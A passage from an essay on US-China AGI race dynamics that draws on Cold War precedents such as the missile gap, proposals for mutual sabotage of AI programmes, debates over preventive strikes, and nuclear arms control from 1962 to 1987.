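| August 1958 | 1960 | 100 |
| August 1958 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest | 500 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 50 to 200, depending on the agency |
| September 1961 | That month | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later evidence | 1961 | About 4 |

The early figures were estimates of what Soviet factories could build if Moscow made missiles a priority. The agencies had little evidence of what the factories were actually building, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made matters worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In fact, his first missile was so large and took so long to prepare for launch that he deployed only a handful while his engineers worked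 on a better one.

The armed services' estimates of Soviet strength also matched their own interests. In 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, expected the Soviet Union to have 200 missiles by mid-1961. The CIA expected 150, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected 50.

Photographs from the first American spy satellites helped settle the argument in 1961. That October, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States was well ahead. It had six submarines carrying 96 missiles, dozens of intercontinental missiles and about 600 long-range bombers.

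By then the alarm had changed American plans. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but had sped up several missile programmes anyway. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In March 1961 he asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and for enough factory capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast. He did not reverse these increases when estimates of the Soviet missile force fell. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles in 41 submarines. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted that year that the country would not have needed so many if it had known more about Soviet plans.

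The Soviet Union responded by sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for the weakness that Gilpatric had exposed, and by building intercontinental missiles until it overtook the United States around 1970. Soviet generals and weapons designers had their own reasons for wanting a large force, so American missiles do not explain all of this. Supporters of the deterrence model can also point out that Khrushchev threatened West Berlin throughout these years but never took it.

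Khrushchev's boasts are the better argument for the spiral model. He was trying to deter the United States with weapons he did not have, and he helped persuade it to build hundreds that it might not have built otherwise. A Chinese company or official who exaggerated progress towards AGI could have the same effect on Washington, as could an American on Beijing. Satellite photographs eventually allowed the United States to count Soviet missiles, but they cannot show how capable an AI model is. If the Pentagon gets its $46 billion for computing centres, it is unlikely to close them even if China is later estimated to have been further behind than it thought.

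### A race described mostly by Americans

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. Critics soon complained that the commission had shown very little evidence that China was heading toward AGI. Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to study AGI, a much smaller step than the commission recommended.

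The commissioners are civilians with no military command, but Chinese officials can read their report. The original Manhattan Project produced a weapon that the United States used less than a month after its first test, so few comparisons would sound less defensive. Katzke and Futerman find similar signals in what American AI executives write. In a 2024 essay, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, and the Chinese Communist Party has spent decades trying to avoid a similar collapse.

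Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who says the story that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They mostly agree. They think some people who tell the story believe it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose, and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit. They also doubt that the US government fully believes in the race, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But they warn that China may start racing if enough Americans insist that it already is.

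The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It traces American policy from the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage to the export controls that began in October 2022. The controls were meant to slow China down, but they also gave Chinese firms such as Huawei a strong reason to build a domestic chip industry. That is one of the clearest signs of a spiral so far, though China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022.

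An obvious objection is that Beijing's military ambitions are real, whatever Americans say. The Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. Xi has told the PLA to adopt AI faster and has not ruled out taking Taiwan by force. The Cairo Review says that China's leading AI developers have little or no connection to its armed forces, but American intelligence agencies say that civilian AI companies are helping to modernise the military. Some Chinese executives now talk about superintelligence too, as the head of Alibaba did in September 2025.

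*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, takes the reply further. In July 2026 Xi gave a speech that presented Beijing as the leader of a new global order for AI. CSIS concluded that China had "declared its intentions to dominate the United States in the AI race". Days later it ran an exercise in which members of Congress played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Wanting to lead the world's rules on AI is a lesser aim than wanting to dominate the United States. An opponent trained on a record of past attacks will probably attack, so the exercise may have taught the members to expect China to be aggressive.

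This reply doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, because China can be expanding its armed forces quickly without racing to build AGI, and the public record fits that description fairly well. The military expansion would justify strengthening the defence of Taiwan. It is much weaker support for an American crash programme to build AGI, since nobody has publicly shown that China has such a programme. The main weakness in his case is that it relies on what outsiders can see, and a government racing in secret would look much the same.

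### Threatening sabotage

A leader who expects the rival to win the race and thinks losing would be disastrous may consider a preventive attack, striking the rival's programme now for fear of what it will be able to do later. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, tried to turn this danger into a source of stability. They opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI because they expected China to sabotage it.

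Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff in which each state would stop the other's attempt to dominate it through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The response might begin with spying, then move to secretly corrupting the software used to train the model, then to attacking power or cooling systems, and finally to bombing the data centres. Knowing this should deter both states from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think Washington and Beijing are already in this position and should make it safer, for example by telling each other what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

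According to Rendall and colleagues, Hendrycks and his colleagues worry that officials afraid of falling behind would accept "a double-digit risk of losing control". A credible threat of sabotage would make that gamble pointless, because a state that rushed would lose its project before it gained anything. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, this scheme depends on stopping the rival before it succeeds.

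A saboteur therefore has to know when to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives reasons to think China would notice an American breakthrough in time. AI has improved fairly steadily, so a decisive lead would probably take months or years to develop. If progress were much slower, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage, so China would have nothing to stop. But an unexpected improvement in algorithms could catch China unprepared. The Cairo Review expects so much uncertainty about who is close to AGI that a state might make the opposite mistake and attack a rival that was not close at all.

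Sabotage might also fail. A developer can copy a trained model to another site, so destroying one building may not destroy the model. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply to the proposal *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

The threat of sabotage may even make sabotage harder. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways a state can prevent an attack on its AGI project: protect the project so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something better than attacking. Protection includes strengthening the buildings and hiding them. A state that fears sabotage will want to do both, so its rival will see less of its progress and have to guess more.

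The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, fighting over activity that looks harmless, but they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state might be more likely to attack if it thought a cyberattack or a few conventional missiles would not provoke nuclear retaliation. Mueller adds that threats of retaliation work poorly against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced American chips are made, if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

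If mutual sabotage worked as Hendrycks and his colleagues hope, it would slow the race, because neither state could expect to finish first. But each side must believe that the other can see enough, strike accurately and stop there. If either doubts this, the more likely result is a second competition, in cyberweapons and hidden data centres.

### What Stokes recommended

*Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, a former official in the Obama White House, brought preventive attack into public debate in August 2026. According to CNAS, he advised the government to run an exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. At an event on September 3, he said that agencies including the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such an intervention.

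The report also describes how a state that had fallen behind could intervene. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that such a state could try to sabotage the leader's AGI "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He called the last option, destroying data centres with missiles and bombs, "the most dangerous".

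Stokes wanted the US government to examine whether it could bomb China, including whether it could strike before China had AGI, but he did not recommend an attack or say at what point the United States should launch one. He also called for diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI, and for preparations to steal the technology if China got it first.

Some of this was lost as the story spread. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents something a lagging state could do as something the United States should do. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called striking data centres for what they might do in future "the height of recklessness". That is a fair criticism of a strike, but less so of an exercise. RAND had already run similar exercises. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed when some players recommended hindering a Chinese AGI programme in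 the scenario that Predd and colleagues describe.

Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, responded to Stokes with an editorial. *Military strikes on China's data centers?* calls talk of such strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism" and treats the proposal as a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology have moved from disputes over rules to "fantasies of force". It also stresses that CNAS is close to the government and suggests that these ideas could become policy when its staff take official jobs. That concern is reasonable, since CNAS staff often take such jobs.

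This is close to what the spiral model predicts. Stokes recommended planning for a remote possibility, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* presented that as a preview of American policy. But the newspaper writes partly to influence readers abroad, and its angry editorial does not show what the Central Military Commission concluded. The editorial argued that the episode made international cooperation on AI more urgent, and did not call for China to build AGI faster. Xi still went to the United States for a summit later that month.

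### The attack that the United States did not make

The United States had once before considered attacking a Chinese programme, to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In January 1963, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told the director of the CIA that the president considered a Chinese nuclear bomb "intolerable". The Joint Chiefs had used the same word about a Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1949.

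This time the president was pushing hardest. In April, the Chiefs supplied options ranging from diplomatic pressure to sabotage, blockade and air strikes, including one with a nuclear weapon. In July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. Kennedy's staff also discussed sending commandos from Taiwan.

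Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the most careful argument against an attack. He expected a Chinese bomb to change much less than Kennedy feared. The United States would still have an enormous advantage, and China's leaders would know that using the bomb could destroy their country. He also doubted that an attack would achieve much, because American intelligence might have missed important sites and China could rebuild within a few years. Attacking would make the United States look like an aggressor and might lead China to retaliate elsewhere in Asia. In April 1964 he concluded that the danger from a Chinese bomb did not justify the risk of an attack.

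President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers reached a similar view on September 15, seven weeks before an election in which Johnson was running as the candidate of restraint. They preferred letting China test a bomb to attacking it without provocation. They would reconsider if the United States and China were already fighting, and they agreed to ask Moscow again about acting together. The Soviet ambassador told Bundy that he took a Chinese bomb for granted.

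China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964. American analysts had thought a test before the end of the year unlikely and had expected the bomb to use plutonium. The fallout showed that it used enriched uranium, so an attack on the plutonium programme could have missed the material used in the bomb. Robert Johnson's forecast also held up well. China kept a small arsenal for decades, and an American president visited Beijing a little over seven years after the test.

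Several of his reasons apply even more strongly to AGI. Data centres are easier to find than algorithms, and copies of a model are the hardest to find. China had no nuclear weapons in 1963 but now has hundreds with which to retaliate. Training can restart at another site, perhaps within months.

His first reason is the one that might not hold for AGI. He could argue that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance much because the United States had thousands of bombs and knew what they did. That argument could not reassure a president who believed AGI would give China a decisive strategic advantage, even if the belief was wrong. Exaggerated claims about AGI are therefore dangerous in themselves. CNAS thinks AGI would not automatically bring dominance, and if American leaders accepted that, they would have less reason to carry out the options in its report.

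### Whether speed could make the balance clearer

In her chapter of a collection written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a faster race because of the uncertainty behind all these fears. She compares the period before AGI arrives with 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet doubts about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period would leave less time for a disastrous mistake.

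She also expects AGI to help once it arrives. Governments could use it to forecast how a rival would respond to a blockade, or how sanctions would affect other countries. If both sides ran simulations with shared methods, they might agree on the likely consequences of a move even while they distrusted each other's motives. She imagines states and companies building their own systems and adopting common rules for testing them, rather than a single system under the United Nations.

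Her argument assumes that each government can roughly judge the other's progress from published test results, the scale of training and other signs. She suggests tracking computing power and electricity use. She admits that a state that disclosed this information while its rival hid it could be at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. American companies may also be moving towards secrecy. The Cairo Review expects them to keep their most advanced capabilities private and to work more closely with their government.

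The case for going faster also depends on when AGI arrives. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long dangerous period to shorten. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If his forecast is closer, going faster would save little time, and some of that time would come from safety testing. Brundage says companies once held back finished models for many months, while outside testers now often get a few days or weeks.

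The missile gap supports Kreps on the value of clear information, but that information came from satellites, not from building missiles faster. It reassured the Americans that they were ahead, but it did not calm everyone. Khrushchev learned that the Americans knew how weak he was, and a few months later he decided to send missiles to Cuba.

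## When shared fear led to agreement: nuclear arms control from 1962 to 1987

The missiles that Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals and to stop most kinds of nuclear test. An agreement in 1972 limited missile defences, and another in 1987 abolished a class of missiles. If shared fear can restrain an arms race, we should find evidence of it in this period.

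### How a common danger can outweigh rivalry

A shared danger leads two sides to cooperate only if both see it and each knows that the other sees it too. Abraham and colleagues called this "common knowledge" and thought coordination on AGI would need it. Each side's leaders also need enough power at home to overrule the officers, companies or legislators who would lose from restraint.

Some political scientists call it "securitisation" when leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and so win support for measures they could not otherwise justify. Usually they are defending one state against another. *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) extended the idea to threats against something larger than a state. Here, macrosecuritisation means treating a danger as a threat to all humanity that outranks the threats states pose to each other. This is hard to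 achieve because states easily come to see one another as threats, while anyone who speaks for the whole world struggles to find an audience. Earlier versions of the theory concentrated on states for this reason.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his dissertation on why such attempts keep failing. In his summary, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argued that no world authority can act for humanity, so the result depends on whether the great powers agree. Within each power, people who want to protect humanity compete with people who want to protect the nation. Sears thought the winner depended on how stable the balance of power was, how strong the domestic groups on each side were, and what leaders believed about the threat. In his view, the attempt fails when fear of "the Other" is greater than fear of the common danger. One of his three main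 cases was AI since 2014.

According to *Nathan Sears* (Belfield 2023), Sears judged that the great powers had agreed to act against biological weapons, nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on climate change, AI or international control of atomic energy. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, doubted that the biological weapons treaty was a success, since the Soviet Union cheated on it. He also thought Sears had overlooked a good example of consensus in the limits on missile defence.

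Matthew Rendall, who co-wrote the paper on the dangers of an AI race, has built on Sears's work. His *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* gives two reasons why nuclear weapons still exist. First, when they were new, leaders disagreed about how dangerous they were. Truman was only half persuaded that they required extraordinary measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. Second, by the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had organised their defences around the weapons, and giving them up had become very difficult.

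His other reason is that nuclear weapons appear to make big wars rarer but the next one far worse. A government that keeps them benefits now and will probably leave the disaster to somebody else. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, cites American surveys from the 1980s in which people thought nuclear war quite likely but ranked unemployment and inflation as bigger problems, because war was something to worry about later. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, similarly find that policymakers tend to "eternalize" threats such as nuclear weapons and climate change, which seems to mean accepting them as permanent.

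Sears and Rendall try to explain why states don't remove a danger altogether. The agreements of 1963, 1972 and 1987 were much less ambitious, and leaders could support all three for ordinary national reasons as well as out of fear for humanity.

### Cuba and the hotline

During the missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev feared both each other and what their own forces might do. On October 27, 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without asking Moscow, killing the pilot. The same day, another American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Neither leader wanted these incidents, either of which could have started a war. They are about as close as nuclear history comes to loss of control, though it was people rather than machines who acted outside their leaders' intentions.

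Officers on both sides were more willing than their political leaders to risk nuclear war. The Joint Chiefs unanimously wanted to bomb the missile sites in Cuba, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told Kennedy that a blockade would be almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich. Khrushchev later told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had asked his military advisers whether they could assure him that standing firm would not kill 500 million people. He said they looked at him as though he were out of his mind or a traitor. The story was flattering to him, but he did withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American ones from Turkey.

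The crisis also showed how badly the two governments communicated. A long letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled giving his coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to link their capitals by teleprinter, with the American machines in the Pentagon. In 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Kosygin and Johnson used this "hotline" to explain what their navies were doing.

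The hotline did not require either side to give up weapons, so neither military had much reason to resist it. It made an accidental war less likely but did not slow the arms race.

### The test ban and the Chiefs' price

The test ban grew out of an older fear of radioactive fallout, which American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere had spread around the world. By the late 1950s scientists were finding milk and children's teeth contaminated with strontium-90, which collects in bones. Talks on stopping all tests began in 1958, and both countries paused their tests that year, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

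The Cuban crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to try again for a test ban. Kennedy also hoped a ban would obstruct China's bomb programme. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with Beijing, so signing a treaty with the Americans would do less harm to his relations with China.

The Joint Chiefs opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. In the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, published by the Office of the Historian, the Chiefs warned that the Soviet Union could make significant advances with secret tests too small to detect, while the United States fell behind by complying. They would accept only a ban that allowed the United States to carry out small tests.

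In June 1963, the Joint Chiefs concluded that a complete test ban without adequate inspection was incompatible with national security, according to the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*. On July 2, Khrushchev proposed banning tests everywhere except underground. This removed most of the inspection problem, because the Chiefs did not need inspectors on Soviet soil if underground tests stayed legal. They did not trust the Soviet Union any more than before, but the new treaty would depend much less on Soviet honesty.

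The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on August 5. A week later the Chiefs set out four conditions for a limited ban, published in the Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. The first was that the United States should not accept limits if the Soviet Union had, or could gain, a significant advantage in any militarily important kind of nuclear weapon. The second was that secret tests could not upset the balance, and the third was that the United States could withdraw quickly. The fourth was that if the treaty fell short on any of these, it had to bring enough other benefits to compensate.

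They thought it did fall short, because the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs. They accepted it because it might ease tensions and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and because Kennedy agreed to four safeguards:

- an aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests
- well-funded weapons laboratories that could keep their best scientists
- preparations to resume atmospheric tests at short notice
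- better equipment for detecting foreign tests

The safeguards won over most of the senior officers, at least in public. Time's *Defense* quotes the Chiefs' joint statement to the Senate, in which they called the treaty's military disadvantages "not so serious as to render it unacceptable". Senators suspected that the Chiefs were only going along with what the president had already done, and asked whether they would have supported the treaty before American negotiators initialled it. General Earle Wheeler of the Army thought he would probably have reached the same decision, and General David Shoup of the Marines said he had been in favour from the start. Only LeMay demurred. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles, opposed the treaty.

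Time reported that Secretary of State Dean Rusk began his testimony by admitting that people might wonder why three administrations had worked so hard for a test ban while piling up nuclear weapons. The Senate heard many assurances that the buildup would continue. A speech from the debate, preserved as the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), records a promise that the government would maintain American superiority by "intensive underground testing programs". The speaker said that every witness before the committee except Edward Teller thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

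Both superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, and fallout dropped sharply within a few years. But underground testing increased (Gerber, 2023, *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*), and about two-thirds of all American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after the treaty. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, calls the treaty a major success for public health but argues that it helped the two sides develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The treaty also removed the harm that had frightened the public most, and with it much of the pressure for a complete ban.

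Kennedy needed the Chiefs' consent to get two-thirds of the Senate, and they used that leverage to protect the programmes they cared about. It is hard to say he conceded too much, since without the safeguards they demanded he might have had no treaty, and both countries would have gone on testing underground anyway. But if a president asked today's generals to support a limit on AGI, they would probably want similar concessions, such as a larger research budget and freedom to continue any work the agreement did not mention.

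### McNamara's argument at Glassboro

By the mid-1960s both countries were developing missiles to shoot down other missiles, and the Soviet Union had begun to install some around Moscow. In December 1966 the Joint Chiefs unanimously urged Johnson to build an American system. McNamara, who was still defence secretary, thought it would be very expensive and leave the country no safer.

He reasoned that if the Soviet Union could stop 100 incoming warheads, the United States would have to add at least 100 more to be sure of retaliating. It would probably add several hundred, because it could not be certain how well the defence worked. Soviet planners would see the extra warheads and add interceptors or missiles of their own. An extra warhead generally cost less than the means to stop it, so both sides would spend money on a competition that the defender would lose.

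In June 1967, Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and asked McNamara to explain this to him over lunch. McNamara later recalled that Kosygin went red in the face, pounded the table and told him that "defense is moral, offense is immoral". This was a natural reaction from the leader of a country that had lost over 20 million people after a German invasion. It also shows that two governments can fear different things about the same weapon, since McNamara feared the arms race that missile defence would set off and Kosygin feared having no defence.

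The United States was already responding to the missile defence around Moscow. Its engineers were developing a missile that could send each of several warheads to a different target, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. Some American analysts also thought that a network of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles near Tallinn was a second missile defence. By the time most of them had ruled this out, the new warheads had strong support. Laboratories developed those warheads with underground tests, which the 1963 treaty allowed.

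### How Soviet views changed

Soviet leaders took about two years to accept McNamara's argument. American and Soviet scientists had been discussing missile defence at private conferences since 1964, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits these contacts with changing minds in Moscow. In July 1967, a month after Glassboro, Andrei Sakharov, who had designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, wrote to the Party leadership urging it to accept the American proposal for limits. The Party would not let him publish his views.

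A less flattering explanation is that Moscow may have negotiated because its own system was weak and the American one was advancing. The Moscow system was working poorly, and the Soviet military cut the number of interceptors it planned to install. In 1969 Richard Nixon, who had succeeded Johnson, began building an American system, which survived a Senate vote that August by the narrowest possible margin. Soviet generals could now expect to face better American technology. People who favour negotiating from strength argue that this persuaded Moscow to negotiate. Their view has some merit, because even a Soviet leader who had ignored the argument against missile defences could see the construction. Both explanations are probably partly right, but without the argument against missile defences, Moscow might have responded to the American system by building a bigger one.

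The Soviet armed forces took part in the talks that began in late 1969, but guarded their secrets. Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior general in the delegation, took an American aside and asked him not to describe Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, who were not supposed to know about them. The military's control may have helped the talks as much as it hindered them. The General Staff, which planned Soviet operations, had to approve any position, and once it did, no powerful group in Moscow was left to oppose that position.

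In May 1972, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that allowed each country two missile defence sites, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors apiece. The United States closed its only site in 1976, after a few months of full operation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. During those three decades, neither country tried to defend all its territory against the other's missiles, so the treaty probably prevented an expensive race to build missile defences.

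### The warheads the treaty left out

A second agreement, signed on the same day, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Each side had a reason to avoid such a limit. The United States was ahead in multiple warheads, and its armed forces wanted to keep the advantage. The Soviet Union had not yet tested its own and did not want to stop before it caught up.

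By 1978 the United States had 550 land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each. Those 1,046 missiles could hit some 6,600 targets, although the number of launchers had not changed. The Soviet Union began to deploy multiple warheads, known as MIRVs, in the mid-1970s, on larger missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreements for Nixon, admitted in 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world."

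Putting several warheads on each missile was expensive, and it also dangerously increased the incentive to fire first. An attacker with single-warhead missiles uses up at least one of them for every enemy missile it destroys, whereas one missile with ten warheads can threaten several silos. Limits on Soviet defences largely removed the original reason for American multiple warheads, but the programme continued. As in 1963, the Joint Chiefs gave conditional support. They backed the 1972 agreements on the understanding that the government would modernise its nuclear forces, improve its intelligence and continue weapons research.

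McNamara and his Soviet counterparts had both come to fear one kind of arms race. Their shared fear was enough to stop that race, but it did not extend to the missiles themselves.

### The frightening autumn of 1983

The next confrontation arose after the Soviet Union aimed new missiles at Western Europe and NATO planned to install American missiles in response. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a research programme on missile defence that seemed to threaten the 1972 treaty. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month Soviet computers wrongly indicated that American missiles had been launched, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm.

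In November 1983, NATO officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe, saw the activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. A US government review in 1990 concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Historians still argue about how dangerous the episode was, and Simon Miles found little evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack.

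Senior Soviet officers were frightened, though they were not about to fire. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, later told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that in 1983 he had believed the United States might start a war. For the moment, this fear of their rival led to more alerts and more weapons.

The exercise affected Reagan differently. A week later he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack. He had also recently watched a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which depressed him, and been briefed on American plans for nuclear war. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech. He had learned that his rival was afraid, the second step in the mechanism, but he kept building weapons.

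### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, published a study in *Science* on how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton nuclear war, the smoke blocked so much sunlight that temperatures in the middle of continents fell to between −15 and −25°C for weeks. They found that a much smaller attack might have a similar effect if it burned enough cities. Soviet scientists got comparable results with their own model.

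If the nuclear winter theory was right, a state could ruin its own harvests by launching a successful nuclear attack, even if nobody retaliated. Nuclear weapons would then endanger whoever used them, much as AGI would in the view of people who fear losing control of it. However, better models soon predicted a milder cooling, and by 1986 some researchers were calling it a nuclear autumn. The Pentagon accepted in 1985 that the effect was possible, but its procurement goals did not change, and it used the effect to argue for policies it already had, including missile defence.

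Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, said years later that the research had been "a great stimulus to us". A leader's memory of his own motives isn't strong evidence, but other accounts agree that he was unusually worried. Rendall says leaders tended to talk about disarmament without facing what it would require, and calls Gorbachev the major exception. Rendall attributes his approaches to the West partly to economic trouble and partly to deep concern about nuclear war. The explosion at the Chernobyl power station in April 1986 gave Gorbachev direct experience of how hard it was to deal with a release of radiation far smaller than a nuclear war would cause.

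Public anxiety was also at its height. According to Rendall, Americans ranked nuclear war among the country's main problems for only a few years in the mid-1980s, and in a 1984 survey 86% were unsure whether life on Earth would survive a nuclear war.

### The General Staff and the 1987 treaty

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Akhromeyev's General Staff had drafted the plan. Some of the Soviet officials involved later said the officers had thought the proposal was safe to make, because the Americans were sure to refuse and the Soviet Union would get credit for offering. If that is true, Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than the officers had intended.

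He and Reagan met at Reykjavik that October. Akhromeyev led the Soviet experts in an all-night session and agreed to halve long-range forces. The leaders came close to agreeing to eliminate all their ballistic missiles or even all nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on confining missile defence research to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. No one had consulted the American Chiefs. Their chairman, Admiral William Crowe, told Reagan two weeks later that giving up ballistic missiles within ten years would put the country at high risk.

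In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that Reagan limit missile defence as a condition for an agreement on missiles in Europe. Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, had publicly recommended dropping the condition. In May a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft past the Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss his defence minister and the head of the air defence forces, which made it easier for him to overrule the military.

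In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate all their land-based missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Akhromeyev helped to negotiate the treaty and defended it at home, though he complained in his memoirs that Gorbachev had given away the Oka, a missile which the General Staff did not think the treaty covered. Akhromeyev had a sound military reason to support the treaty as a whole, because it removed American missiles in West Germany that Soviet planners feared could reach their command posts within minutes.

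Some Western officers disliked the treaty for the same reason. General Bernard Rogers, who had just retired as NATO's commander in Europe, thought it gave up weapons that the alliance needed to deter a Soviet invasion. The American Chiefs nevertheless supported it before the Senate, which approved it in 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

Fear of nuclear war gave Reagan and Gorbachev a reason to agree, but fear alone had not produced an agreement in 1983, when Soviet leaders were at least as frightened. By 1987 Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. He thought the danger came from the weapons as much as from the Americans, and he could dismiss officials who opposed him. Sears's emphasis on leaders' beliefs and domestic groups fits this case well.

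### What happened to the stockpiles

The American figures below come from declassified government counts. The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who spent decades tracking nuclear arsenals. All figures are rounded.

| Year | Event | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | 25,500 | 3,300 |
| 1963 | Hotline and test ban | 28,100 | 4,300 |
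| 1967 | Glassboro | 31,300 | 8,400 |
| 1972 | Missile defence treaty | 26,500 | 14,500 |
| 1983 | War scare | 23,300 | 36,000 |
| 1986 | Reykjavik | 23,300 | 40,000 |
| 1987 | Treaty on missiles in Europe and Asia | 23,600 | 38,000 |
| 1991 | First treaty to cut long-range weapons | 19,000 | 29,000 |

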